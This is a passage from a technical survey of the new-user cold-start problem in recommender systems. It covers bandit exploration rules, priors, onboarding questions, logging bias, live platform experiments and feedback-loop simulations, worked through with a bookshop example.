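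Bandit algorithms face this problem too, because they have to show users something before they have any feedback. Silva, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of first recommendations based on exploration or exploitation approaches*, compared opening with random items, popular items or a mixture designed to combine exploration with exploitation. Every algorithm first learned from the same kind of opening, and the researchers then measured how well it recommended items. The mixture gave better results without requiring more from the user. Silva, Werneck and colleagues (2021), in *A contextual approach to improve the user's experience in interactive recommendation systems*, then opened with a mix of popular items and high-entropy items, meaning those on which past users' reactions varied most. This method outperformed seven others on three datasets.

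*User Cold-start Problem in Multi-armed Bandits* (2023) is the fullest version of this work and covers three domains. It found that random or popular first items harmed the bandits' performance, and that performance depended directly on the choices in the first trials. It proposes starting with items that could reveal a lot about the user and that she may also enjoy. This method outperformed ten others in the long run by a statistically significant margin.

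This is good evidence that the opening affects later interactions. But it compares the average performance of whole algorithms rather than following one user through two different openings, so it can't show the curve D(n) or distinguish lock-in from a slow recovery.

### Group averages and imported data

If the shop knows something about a new customer, such as her age or how she arrived at the site, it can start from the average of similar customers. This usually works better than starting from the average of all customers, but it ignores differences within the group. Suppose half of a group clicks on 80% of crime novels and the other half on 20%. The group average is 50%, which is too low for the first half and too high for the second.

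Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild*, designed a system with this in mind for a university quiz game that gets new players each year. It uses earlier players' answers to sort players into hidden groups and questions into types. A new player's registration details give only a probability of belonging to each group, so two players with the same details can end up in different groups after answering some questions. For each type of question, the system averages the groups' success rates, weighted by those probabilities, and turns the result into a Beta prior.

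All these priors have the same fixed strength, regardless of how much past data they are based on. Otherwise, a group with 10,000 recorded answers might produce a prior of Beta(6000, 4000), which a new player's answers could barely shift in a 25-day game. The records may justify great confidence about the group's average, but much less about any one member.

In simulations, starting from earlier players' data improved early recommendations. Lebedeva and colleagues also ran a randomized trial with 713 registered participants. Between the early and late periods, the share of correct answers changed more for players who used the system than for players who got random questions. The trial tested the complete system, so it didn't isolate the effect of the starting estimates.

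An overly strong prior can keep the bookshop from learning a customer's tastes for a long time. Suppose the customer's details place her in a group that clicks on 60% of dinosaur books and 40% of crime novels, the reverse of her own tastes. The shop starts with those estimates, so it shows her dinosaur books. Its estimate for dinosaur books falls towards her true rate of 40%, which is also its estimate for crime novels. It tries a crime novel only when a run of misses takes the dinosaur estimate below 40%. If the prior is worth 10 observations, the shop shows a median of roughly 40 to 50 dinosaur books before it tries a crime novel. If the prior is worth 100, the median is well over 3,000. The wait grows with about the square of the prior's strength, because the shop depends on a chance run of misses to correct it.

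Data from another shop or service can cause the same problem. *Efficient Transfer Learning via Causal Bounds* (2023) reports a simulation in which a bandit algorithm with six options started from reward estimates that came from a different environment and were partly wrong. A larger sample from the old environment led to more regret in the new one, an effect known as negative transfer, because it made the algorithm more confident in estimates that no longer applied.

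A new service may have no earlier users to learn from. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, used a language model's general knowledge instead. They asked the model, for example, how much a particular Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour on a journey. They converted the answers into starting weights for a standard choice model, then updated the weights as the traveller's real choices came in. Across seven datasets, the first predictions were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than those from an uninformed prior. The two largest gains slightly overstate the benefit, because on those datasets the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing.

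Arcanjo and colleagues also worked out how many real people a company would have to survey to match the language model. Matching it on log-loss, a score that penalizes confident mistakes, took between about 6 and 40 people. Matching it on accuracy took at most about 6 on all but one dataset. A language model is therefore a reasonable source of starting assumptions for a service's first few dozen users, and a small survey is better after that.

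Most of the benefit came from the model's knowledge of the task rather than its inferences about the person. Giving it a traveller's details, such as age and car ownership, raised accuracy on London travel choices from 46.8% to 61.9%, but personal details slightly lowered accuracy on four of the seven datasets. An assistant that guesses a user's attributes from a few facts runs a similar risk.

The language model was also far too confident. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each quantity, they had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before the system learned at a reasonable speed. They also tried setting the prior's width from the spread of eight repeated answers. After six real choices, that system had a log-loss of 0.765, compared with 0.624 for one with a wider, fixed spread (lower is better). Similar answers show that the model is consistent, but the traveller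 may still be unusual. A designer who uses a language model this way should take the prior's mean from the model and set the prior's width separately.

### Asking the user

A system can also ask users about their preferences. A direct answer is usually less noisy than a click, and it can cover topics that the first page doesn't show. But answering takes effort, and Silva and colleagues (2019) note that users may not be able to define their preferences clearly and that many shoppers won't give personal details before they buy anything. Someone who signs up to buy a present may also answer with the present in mind. A misleading answer can do more damage than a misleading click if the system treats answers as more reliable.

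The choice of questions matters because users will answer only a few. Suppose half of a shop's customers are crime readers. If 80% of crime readers and 20% of other customers like a certain detective novel, then a customer who likes it has an 80% chance of being a crime reader. A novel that half of each group likes also divides customers evenly, but knowing whether a customer likes it doesn't help identify her group. So the best questions are those that different kinds of users tend to answer differently.

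*High Accuracy and Low Regret for User-Cold-Start Using Latent Bandits* (2023) describes a common way to apply this idea. The system clusters past users into groups, then builds a decision tree in which each answer determines the next item to rate and each branch ends in a group. This method needs few questions, but one wrong answer near the top can send a user down the wrong branch, and the system then assigns her all the preferences of a group she doesn't belong to.

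Early research tried to find out how many ratings to ask for. Višňovský, Kaššák and colleagues (2014), in *The Cold-start Problem*, added users' ratings one at a time and checked whether the system assigned each user to the same cluster as it did with her full history. Accuracy rose quickly at first, then more slowly after about 21 ratings on a film dataset and 68 on a joke dataset. They concluded that a system should stop requiring ratings around that point, since each extra one improves accuracy less.

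The levelling-off is probably real, and Gusak and colleagues also found it with later recommenders and far fewer interactions. The exact numbers are less reliable. A user's early cluster has to match her final one as the early ratings approach her full set. The film dataset also includes only people with at least 20 ratings, so that cutoff may explain the figure of 21.

More recent work applies the same principles to language models, where the preferences concern how to answer and not what to buy. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, point out that a physical therapist and a patient may ask the same question about back pain but need very different replies. Their system, CAPE, has two parts:

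- Before meeting any new user, it learns from complete profiles of other people how preferences go together, for example that people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too.
- With a new user, it keeps a probability distribution over the kinds of person she might be. It picks the next question according to how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty, updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, and finally predicts all her preferences, including those it never asked about.

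In one CAPE example, a user who strongly rejects a conversational tone next gets a question about formal definitions, while a user who wants that tone gets one about humour.

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE with simulated users on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems. Each user cared about only two to four of the possible preferences, and each method could ask five questions. Replies were scored on a scale where 0% matches a reply written with no knowledge of the user and 100% matches one written with the user's complete true profile. CAPE averaged 80.8%. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions, with a reward only for the final reply, averaged 68.5%. It had often learned a fixed list of questions, and on the mathematical problems it asked every user the same ones regardless of their answers.

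The most useful comparison for a designer is with a method that asked no questions and assumed the population's average preferences. It scored between 72% and 82%, averaging about 75.5%, and beat the reinforcement-learning method on three of the four sets of problems. Five well-chosen questions added only about five points to this good starting assumption. The choice of questions mattered even less, since picking them at random took just one more question to reach the same result. Most of CAPE's advantage comes from using correlations between preferences.

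Relying on correlations learned from a population can also spread a mistake from one preference to others. If a user rejects a conversational tone by accident, CAPE also lowers its estimate of her interest in humour, and may use its remaining questions on formality. The tests don't measure this, because the simulated users answered consistently. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences are noisier and change over time, and that the correlations can carry social biases. They recommend that systems tell users when a reply relies on inferred preferences and let them correct the inference. Another safeguard would be to ask again later about a preference that an early answer seemed to settle.

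### Leaving the user room to move

All these methods judge starting assumptions and first questions by how well the system then predicts what the user wants. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) proposes another test, counting how many items the user could still get the system to recommend. The paper calls an item reachable if some allowed change to the user's ratings would make the system recommend it.

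Some recommender models describe each item and each user with a list of d numbers, and predict a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The system calculates a user's list from her ratings, so the items she rates limit the values that list can take. Suppose a simple model has one number each for dinosaurs, crime and cookery, and the onboarding page contains only dinosaur books. The user can lower the ranking of dinosaur books by rating them badly. But her numbers for crime and cookery stay at zero however she rates those books, so she can't get crime novels ranked above cookbooks.

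Some recommendation models represent each item as a list of d numbers. Dean and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, a user of such a model can reach every item if the model can recommend every item to somebody and the user can rate d items that differ enough (formally, their lists must be linearly independent). A model with 16 numbers per item would need 16 suitable ratings, and one with 512 would need 512. Very similar onboarding items also make change harder, because the user has to give more extreme ratings to move their profile by the same amount.

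Dean and colleagues tested these ideas on about 10 million film ratings. The share of films that users could reach by editing their past ratings rose quickly with the length of their history and then levelled off. Larger models levelled off later and at a higher share. They also kept the existing ratings fixed and let users react to only five new films. At every model size, users could reach slightly more films when those five were chosen at random than when they were the five with the highest predicted ratings.

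This creates a tradeoff in choosing the model's size for onboarding. A small model lets a new user change their recommendations more with a handful of ratings. But by a conservative test, the smallest model could recommend only about 60% of the films to anyone with a history of under 100 films, compared with about 99% for the two largest. The films it left out tended to be less popular, so users with unusual tastes would lose the most.

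Reachability doesn't measure how likely a user is to get a recommendation, only whether she could. A crime novel may be reachable only through a pattern of ratings that no crime reader would give, and the analysis covers a single round of reactions. Finding the best onboarding set by this measure is also computationally hard, so Dean and colleagues suggest using it to compare sets a designer already has in mind. In the bookshop, it would favour a page with one book from each of several topics over a page of likely favourites, even if her ratings of either page would predict her tastes equally well. Reachability can't replace exploration in later sessions, because she may not rate the crime novel when it appears.

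## Exploring during a new user's first sessions

Suppose a well-chosen first page offers the bookshop's customer a crime novel, but she happens to ignore it and then clicks on a dinosaur book. Her observed click rates are now 0 out of 1 for crime fiction and 1 out of 1 for dinosaur books, although her true rates are 60% and 40%. A greedy policy that relies on observed rates will never show her crime fiction again. Three standard exploration rules will return to it, but they differ in how long they take and how many clicks they lose afterwards.

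### How the three rules choose

Under epsilon-greedy, the shop picks a topic at random with a small probability ε and otherwise shows the topic with the highest observed rate. If ε is 10% and there are two topics, each item has a 5% chance of being a randomly chosen crime novel, so the first retry comes after 20 items on average. The customer clicks on it with probability 0.6, which raises the observed rate for crime fiction to 1/2. The shop then switches to crime fiction as soon as the observed rate for dinosaur books falls below 1/2, which must happen eventually because their true rate is 40%. If she ignores the retry, crime fiction has 0 clicks out of 2, and it will usually take at least two clicks to overtake dinosaur books, with about 20 items between tries.

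An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule adds a larger bonus to the estimates for topics the system has rarely shown. *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System* (Guo, Naeff and colleagues, 2023) uses a bonus of γ√(ln N/n) for short videos at Meta, where N is the number of recommendations the user has received, n is the number from that topic, and γ sets the strength of exploration. In the paper's example, a user has clicked on 99 of 100 football videos and 1 of 3 romance videos. The estimated click rate for romance is much lower but also much less certain, and the rule shows a romance video next if γ is above about 0.64.

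With the common choice of γ = √2, the bookshop's scores after the misleading start are 0 + 1.18 for crime fiction and 1 + 1.18 for dinosaur books. The shop then shows two more dinosaur books. If she clicks on one of them, dinosaur books score 0.67 + 0.96 = 1.63, while the bonus for crime fiction has grown to 1.67, so the shop shows a crime novel next. It retries crime fiction at this point 84% of the time. Even if she clicks on every dinosaur book, the shop retries crime fiction within five items of the misleading start.

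Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each topic's click rate, draws one random value from each distribution, and shows the topic with the higher draw. With uniform priors, the distributions are now Beta(1,2) for crime fiction and Beta(2,1) for dinosaur books. The chance that crime fiction gets the higher draw is ∫2(1 − x)x² dx from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. As the shop shows more dinosaur books, their draws cluster around 0.4, and a draw for crime fiction exceeds 0.4 with probability 0.6² = 0.36. The chance that the shop tries crime fiction again therefore tends to rise toward 36%. If she ignores the second crime novel too, that limit falls to 0.6³, or about 22%. Further misses lower it but never to zero.

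### The continuing cost

All three rules keep showing some dinosaur books after her clicks have made it clear that she prefers crime fiction. Each dinosaur book shown gets an average of 0.2 fewer clicks than a crime novel would, which is the difference between her true click rates for the two genres.

| Rule | Chance of retrying crime fiction within five items | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 200 per 1,000 items, indefinitely |
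| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 10% | 23% | 10 per 1,000 items after recovery, indefinitely |
| UCB, γ = √2 | 100% | about 26 in the first 1,000 items and 36 in the next 9,000 |
| Thompson sampling | 72% | in the long run, about 6 for each tenfold increase in items |

The UCB figures come from a rough calculation of when the two topics' scores balance. UCB recovers fastest here, but it shows more dinosaur books over the first 1,000 items than epsilon-greedy's random picks do, because its bonus shrinks slowly. Lowering γ to 0.5 reduces the estimate from 130 dinosaur books to about 30, but gives the rule less protection against a run of bad luck.

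Even the one of these rules that loses the most clicks compares well with the greedy policy. After one trial item per topic, the greedy policy locks in to the wrong topic for at least a quarter of customers like this one, so it loses an average of at least 51 clicks per customer over 1,000 items.

Exploration takes longer when there are more topics. If the shop has 50 topics, epsilon-greedy picks a crime novel at random only once in 500 items on average. UCB normally tries every topic once before it compares their scores, which could use up all of a new customer's first sessions. Designers therefore explore broad categories. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) explored video creators on Facebook Watch instead of individual videos, after using viewing records to find creators similar to those the user already liked.

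The prior also matters. The uniform prior, Beta(1,1), has a mean of 50%, which is far too high where successes are rare. If people click on 2% of what they see, a new option needs 48 straight misses before its estimate falls to 2%. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that, for this reason, a system using uniform priors kept showing a poor new option too often. With a prior closer to the usual success rate, exploration declined quickly as evidence accumulated.

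### New users who leave

A new customer may leave before the shop can correct its mistake. Suppose she has a 5% chance of leaving for good after each item she ignores. If she sees only dinosaur books, she stays for an average of 33 items and clicks on 13. If she sees only crime fiction, she stays for an average of 50 and clicks on 30. Her chance of leaving before the shop tries crime fiction again is 36% under epsilon-greedy with ε = 10%, and about 10% under Thompson sampling.

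Exploration can also drive people away. Bastani and colleagues point out that an inappropriate advertisement can lose a customer permanently. In the bookshop, this risk falls on customers whose first clicks reflected their real preferences. If a customer prefers dinosaur books by 60% to 40%, showing her a crime novel instead of a dinosaur book raises the chance that she leaves after that item from 2% to 3%. That is one extra departure per 100 exploratory items, which is probably worth accepting. Exploration would be much harder to justify if the shop chose exploratory books at random from its whole stock and she clicked on only 5% of them, because her chance of leaving after each one would be nearly 5%.

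People with short interaction histories may like exploration less, but the evidence is weak. *Beyond Relevance* (2025) asked simulated users, played by a language model, to compare recommendations with and without exploration. With histories of 50 interactions, they preferred exploration 73% of the time for lists of five items and 61% for lists of ten. With shorter histories, they preferred it less than half the time. Real newcomers might react differently, especially if they don't yet expect recommendations to match their tastes.

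A conservative bandit can limit the harm from exploration by exploring only while its total reward stays within a set amount of a trusted baseline's. If that limit applies to each user separately, the system can explore very little in a user's first sessions, when it most needs to correct the effects of a chance early interaction. Limiting the total shortfall across all users instead allows more exploration in those sessions.

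### Lowering the rate as evidence grows

UCB and Thompson sampling explore less as they learn, but a designer who uses epsilon-greedy has to choose how fast to lower ε. Lowering it too fast brings lock-in back. Suppose the shop explores with probability 1/t² at item t, starting from item 3 after the misleading start. The chance that it never shows another crime novel is then about 82%. This chance stays above zero because the exploration probabilities add up to a finite total.

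With a rate of 1/t, the total grows without limit, so a retry is certain eventually, but 15% of these customers still haven't seen a second crime novel by item 100. A rate of 10/t, capped at 100%, works better here. The shop picks completely at random until item 10 and then explores steadily less, so almost every customer gets an early retry. The random picks lose the shop about 5 clicks over the first 1,000 items and 8 over the first 10,000, compared with 10 and 100 for a constant ε of 10%.

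The disadvantage is that the random picks are concentrated in the first session, when a newcomer is most likely to give up on the shop. A designer could start at about 30% and choose exploratory items from topics that similar customers enjoy. If tastes change, the shop also needs to keep some exploration going instead of letting the rate fall towards zero.

### Exploring per user or across users

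The shop can learn about each customer separately or pool results from many customers. Pooling produces evidence much faster, but it can correct the estimate for the average customer while leaving an individual's profile wrong.

Lebedeva and colleagues tested this in simulations of their quiz game. Each university faculty contained two types of player with opposite strengths, one less common than the other. Two algorithms pooled results by faculty and started with estimates from earlier players. Thompson sampling started without these estimates and learned about each player separately. Yet it averaged 64% correct answers over the game, against 60% and 61% for the pooled algorithms. Among the less common type of player, it averaged 64%, against about 50% for the pooled algorithms. In a second simulation based on real quiz data, its overall advantage was smaller, at 62% against 59%.

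Many systems combine the two approaches. Guo and colleagues at Meta predicted reactions with a model trained on all users, but calculated the UCB bonus from how often each person had seen each topic. This seems sensible for a new user, who benefits from other users' data but still gets exploration based on what she has seen.

### Where to put exploratory items

A page has many slots, so the shop can explore in the less visible ones. *Optimizing Online Advertising with Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) keeps the ordinary ranking in the top slots and uses a bandit only further down, because people may leave a platform if its top results don't interest them. This protects every page. Sending a share of page views entirely to the bandit instead would keep average performance acceptable but could still give some users very poor pages.

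Lower slots provide less evidence, though. Suppose the customer looks at the bottom of the page a fifth of the time and clicks on 60% of the crime novels she notices. A crime novel there gets a click only 12% of the time. If the shop treats every missing click as a sign of dislike, exploration makes its estimate of her interest in crime fiction worse. The shop has to adjust for position or occasionally explore in a slot she will notice.

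The ranking system can also undo the exploration. Its predictions for exploratory items are uncertain, and Mahajan and colleagues report that a well-tuned ranker usually moves such items down. They therefore added a separate step that inserts exploratory videos into the feed at a set rate. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Google in which a language model described each user's existing interests and suggested related new ones, and the system retrieved videos for both. The ranker gave videos for the new interests 41% fewer impressions than videos for existing interests, but users who saw them were 14% more likely to watch them. Part of the higher watch rate may come from the ranker letting through only the most promising exploratory videos.

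### Exploring only when greedy learning fails

Greedy-First, a procedure from Bastani and colleagues' simulations, starts greedily and explores only if necessary. It uses the observed contexts and results to test whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. If the data for some option are too few or too similar, the test fails and a standard exploration algorithm takes over.

The algorithm's expected regret grows only logarithmically, with any number of options and even without covariate diversity. If contexts are varied enough to meet that condition, it very probably never explores. When the test fails, the designer can see which option caused the failure and either explore it or drop it based on current evidence.

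However, the test detects missing evidence rather than wrong choices. In the bookshop, a greedy policy stops showing crime fiction both to customers who like it and to customers who don't. The data look the same for both groups, so Greedy-First would explore for both. Greedy-First was also designed for a stream of different people whose results all feed the same estimates. One customer's first ten items would rarely be enough to show that greedy learning is failing for her, so the rule is better suited to deciding whether the whole system needs exploration.

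### Recording what the system showed, and how likely it was

To learn from exploration, a system must record every item it displayed, including those the user ignored, along with the item's position and the probability with which the system chose it. Suppose half the shop's customers click on 60% of the crime novels they are shown and the other half click on 20%, so the average is 40%. The shop can already roughly tell the two groups apart, and it shows crime fiction with probability 0.9 to the first group and 0.1 to the second. The first group therefore receives 90% of the crime novels shown, which raises the logged click rate to 56%. If the shop used 56% as its starting estimate for new customers, the estimate would be far too high.

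Inverse-propensity weighting corrects the error by dividing each logged click by the probability of showing that item. In 100 visits split evenly between the groups, the first group sees 45 crime novels and clicks on 27, and the second sees 5 and clicks on 1. The corrected total is 27/0.9 + 1/0.1 = 40 clicks per 100 visits, which is the true average. Each click from the second group counts as ten, so rare exploration gives noisy estimates. If the shop never shows crime fiction to the second group, weighting cannot recover that group's click rate.

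The exploration rule affects how easily the shop can record the probability of each choice. With epsilon-greedy, the probabilities are known. With Thompson sampling, the shop must calculate them or estimate them by repeating the random draws many times. UCB makes the same choice every time for a given history, so each recorded probability is 0 or 1, and a designer who wants to reuse the logs should add some randomness.

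Companies train recommenders this way. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google system that weights each logged interaction by the new policy's probability of choosing the item divided by the old policy's. For each user, the system always selects the items it rates highest and draws the rest at random, which keeps the logs useful without making every choice random.

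Weighting by the system's probabilities doesn't fix every bias, because users also choose which items they rate. *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (Schmit and Riquelme, 2018) models a platform that scores each item using past ratings. Each user arrives once, adds her private preference to each score, picks the item with the highest total and rates it. The platform is meant to estimate each item's quality, but the rating also includes the private preference of the user who chose it.

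Suppose novel A has a quality of 0.5 and novel B has a quality of 0. Each reader has a 20% chance of a special liking for each novel, which adds 1 to its value for her. Even if the scores start out correct, the worse novel ends up with the higher average rating. Readers choose B only if they have a special liking for B and none for A, so B's average is 1. Everyone else chooses A, including many readers with no special liking for it, so A's average is about 0.74.

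An estimate is inconsistent if it doesn't converge on the true value, however much data it uses. Schmit and Riquelme model users with this kind of preference and prove that scores converging on average ratings mislead a constant fraction of users forever if the gap in quality between the two best items is small enough. This applies even to scores from UCB and Thompson sampling, because collecting more ratings from self-selected readers doesn't remove the bias. With 100 items and a 2% chance of a special liking for each, the result holds for gaps of up to 0.86.

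One proposed remedy for biased feedback is to assign some items at random. Another is to ask readers how an item compared with their expectations. This question removes a reader's private preference from her answer, but it doesn't help a system that records only clicks. If the platform gets unbiased feedback and tastes vary enough, readers' own choices provide all the exploration it needs, and regret grows only logarithmically. For a new user, the main danger is indirect, because the platform's first recommendations to her may rely on averages biased by earlier readers' private preferences.

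### Live experiments

An ordinary A/B test can easily mismeasure the effect of exploration. The test group gives up some good recommendations to gather data, but if both groups share a model, the control group benefits from that data without giving up any. Guo and colleagues therefore ran their UCB test in two phases. For three weeks, the groups shared a model, and the test group's gain in videos played appeared and then shrank. For the next two weeks, each group had a model trained only on its own data, and the gain grew again, reaching around 0.5%.

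*Design Experiments to Compare Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2026) points out that if all the users in a group contribute to one algorithm's memory, their results depend on one another, and the whole group amounts to a single run of that algorithm. Even a test with a million users can therefore be less conclusive than its size suggests.

Mahajan and colleagues most clearly separated the drawbacks of exploration from its benefits. In a four-week test on Facebook Watch, they split users into four groups according to whether they saw exploratory videos (about 6% of impressions) and whether their model learned from exploration data. Engagement fell by 0.53% among users who saw the videos but whose model didn't learn from the data. If engagement is proportional to impressions, an exploratory video produced about 9% less engagement than the one it replaced. Engagement rose by 0.28% among users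 who didn't see the videos but whose model learned from the data.

Using both together raised the number of creators whom users watched repeatedly by 3.5%, but had no significant effect on total viewing or on daily or weekly retention. The increase is encouraging because users who repeatedly watch more creators tend to engage more later, though that correlation doesn't show that doing so causes them to stay.

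Chen, Wang and colleagues found that increasing variety alone did not significantly improve users' overall enjoyment of the Google recommender. In a live test, they first pushed it to choose more evenly among items, which increased diversity and novelty. A stronger version of this method did slightly worse. They then quadrupled the training reward, but only when a user enjoyed a video on a topic she hadn't engaged with in the past week. Over six weeks, this significantly improved enjoyment and the number of days users returned, though measured diversity was about the same as with the stronger version of the first method. Rewarding new content providers instead of new topics had no clear effect.

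More recent tests also support exploration that looks for relevant new interests. In *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used one language model to propose new interests on a short-video platform and another to select the ones that similar users had liked. Users finished more of the recommended videos and engaged with more topics. Earlier, training the first model on more viewing histories had made no measurable difference, and training it to maximize predicted approval had led it to repeat popular words such as "cat" and "toys".

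The effects on retention are small. Wang, Huang and colleagues ran their Google test for over 30 days and found increases of 0.04% in watch time, 0.03% in active users and 0.04% in the number of topics that users engaged with. On Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, *ConAlign* (2026) corrected the recommender for biased exposure, which raised daily users by 0.069% (95% interval 0.01% to 0.13%) and the number of interests per user by 0.097%. These are mature systems with enormous audiences, so even a tiny percentage can be a large number of people. But the figures are averages, and a large benefit for a few people with badly wrong profiles would produce much the same average as a negligible benefit for everyone.

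Shopping platforms report larger changes in what people see and click. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) added a source of novel recommendations for 10% of users of Dewu, a Chinese shopping app. Its two novelty measures rose by 4.6% and 4.9%, while engagement measures rose by 0.07% to 0.3%. In a seven-day test on the homepage of the retailer JD, *DEGR* (2026) increased click-through by 1.22% with a rule that kept exploratory items diverse and by 0.72% without it. A week is too short to tell whether the gains were just a reaction to novelty.

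None of these platform tests looks at new users separately, and some leave them out. The Google test gave descriptions of interests only to people with enough viewing history. Most of its gain in satisfied watch time came from casual users, which is a hopeful sign for people with little data. In the 2025 test, however, the number of topics rose more among active users.

Lebedeva and colleagues tested exploration on newcomers in their 25-day trial of the quiz game. The result was less favourable than the improvement in correct answers suggests, because only 52 of the 713 registered players contributed to that improvement. These players belonged to the four largest groups, had answered at least 30 questions, and had played both early and late in the game. Among all 93 players who met the last two conditions, the difference was about half as large and could easily have been chance. Thompson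 sampling did not keep more people playing either. About 53% of players assigned to it answered at least one question, and 31% answered at least 30. Among players who got random questions, the figures were 55% and 29%.

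## Simulating feedback loops before launch

The live tests above report averages over very many people, and they cannot show how one customer's page would look if she had bought a crime novel first. A simulation can, because the designer specifies the customer's tastes and can run the program twice, changing only her first purchase. Simulations are also cheap and put no real customers at risk. But the designer has to decide how simulated people behave, and those decisions can determine the result in advance.

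### Building the loop

A simulation of the bookshop needs five parts:

1. A user model gives each customer her tastes, such as a 60% chance of liking a crime novel and a 40% chance of liking a dinosaur book, and lists the books she would find without help.
2. An acceptance rule sets how often she takes a recommendation instead of choosing for herself, and how much an item's position on the page matters.
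3. The recommender should be the code the shop plans to launch. Two yardsticks help in judging it: a recommender that picks at random and one that knows everyone's true tastes.
4. A retraining schedule sets how often the system learns from new purchases.
5. Outcome measures record how well the recommendations fit each customer's true tastes, how varied her purchases are, how much customers resemble one another, and how far sales concentrate on a few titles.

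The program then runs the feedback loop for as many rounds as the designer wants, retraining the system on schedule.

In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach used about the simplest simulation possible. In each of 50 rounds, every user got a list of 30 items, picked one at random and rated it about 4 out of 5, and the system then retrained. They ran eight personalized algorithms on four datasets of films, music and products. Over time, almost all of the algorithms concentrated their recommendations on fewer items. Re-ranking the lists to favour less popular items had a lasting effect on a dense film dataset only when the re-ranking was strong, and it sometimes had little effect on a sparse product dataset.

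These users like whatever they get, much like the customer in the Pólya urn example who clicks on everything. Simulating them is good enough for comparing how algorithms treat popular items, but it can't show whether a system recovers from misjudging someone's tastes, because these users have no tastes of their own.

### Cloning the users

The designer tests for path dependence by running the counterfactual comparison on simulated customers. For each customer, the designer makes a copy with a different first purchase, such as a dinosaur book for a nephew, and uses D(n) to measure the gap between the two.

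For this comparison, the two copies should be in separate runs of the whole simulation, since a recommender that learns from similar users would otherwise treat each copy as the other's closest match and make them more alike. Both runs should also use the same random numbers. The simplest way is to draw a number in advance for every combination of customer, step and item, so that the copies react identically whenever they see the same book at the same step. A second set of pairs, with identical beginnings but different random numbers, shows how large a gap to expect from chance on a live system.

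The average gap can also mislead. If a quarter of the pairs never converge and the others converge completely, the average describes none of them. A tester should report how many pairs still differ by more than a tolerable amount, and how often the page offered the misjudged customer a crime novel. Without the second figure, it is hard to tell lock-in from a case where the customer saw crime novels and ignored them.

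A small example that can be worked out by hand shows how much the acceptance rule matters. Suppose a customer takes the shop's recommendation with probability η at each purchase and otherwise follows her own fixed tastes. The shop recommends each topic with probability equal to its share of her past purchases. Two copies of this customer start with different books, one with a dinosaur book and the other with a crime novel, so at first their shares of dinosaur books differ by 100 percentage points.

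If the expected gap after k purchases is g, the copies' next purchases differ by ηg on average, because only the recommended purchases depend on the past. The new expected gap is (kg + ηg)/(k + 1), so each purchase multiplies the gap by (k + η)/(k + 1).

| Purchases that follow a recommendation (η) | Gap after 10 purchases | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 1 | 0.1 |
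| 20% | 17 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 35 | 11 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 67 | 43 | 27 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The path dependence fades at every rate below 100%, but at 80% the gap takes 32 times as many purchases to halve, and most customers would leave long before then. A designer who guesses 80% when the true rate is 50% would conclude that a gift purchase still matters a lot after 100 purchases, when its effect has shrunk to 11 points.

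The gap also depends on the retraining schedule. If the shop bases its recommendations on the first purchase and never updates them, the gap settles at η. With half of purchases following recommendations, the copies would stay 50 points apart indefinitely. Updating the profile spreads the early mistake into later data, but it also lets the customer's own choices correct it, and in this example the correction has the larger effect.

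### What simulations with fixed tastes have found

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied what happens when a system learns from behaviour that its own recommendations have influenced. They simulated communities of 100 users, added ten new items each round, and averaged the results over ten random starts. Each user had a fixed utility for every item (how much she would get out of it) and knew about 98% of that utility in advance.

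In each round, a user picked the item with the highest product of known utility and a weight for its position in the list. The weight for position n was n^(−0.8), so the tenth item needed about 6.3 times the known utility of the first to be chosen over it. A reader who knew she preferred crime novels would therefore still often choose a dinosaur book because it was at the top of the list.

Chaney and colleagues compared four ordinary recommenders with a random one and an ideal one that knew users' true utilities. In one set of runs, users saw only new items in random order for 50 rounds, then the system trained once and ran for 50 more. In the other set, the system trained after 10 rounds and again in each of the remaining 90. To measure similarity, they paired each user with the user whose profile was most similar and calculated the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both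 had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. Because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, they subtracted the overlap that the same pair had under ideal recommendations.

When the recommender was trained only once, pairs of users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, the excess similarity kept growing under every recommender except the random one, without a matching gain in utility. Users who got less utility than ideal recommendations would have given them also tended to have grown most like their neighbours. Chaney and colleagues interpret this as harm from being pushed towards other people's choices, but the model might simply describe people with unusual tastes badly, which would both lower their utility and make them look more alike. In a preliminary test, weighting the training data to account for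 the system's influence raised utility and reduced similarity.

Repeated training looks harmful here and helpful in the cloning example because the two measure different things. A bookshop that keeps retraining its model can correct the model's errors about one customer while steering all its customers towards the same books.

The best recent simulation of this kind, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), used the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. It trained eight recommenders on the first months of data, then simulated 24 months of choices, retraining the recommenders at the end of each month. Each day, simulated users made as many choices as their real counterparts had made that day. For each choice, a user picked from a list of 20 recommendations with probability η, which was set to 0, 20%, 50%,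 80% or 100%. Otherwise, the user picked from a set in which 40% of the items were generally popular, 40% were the user's own past favourites and 20% were new to the user.

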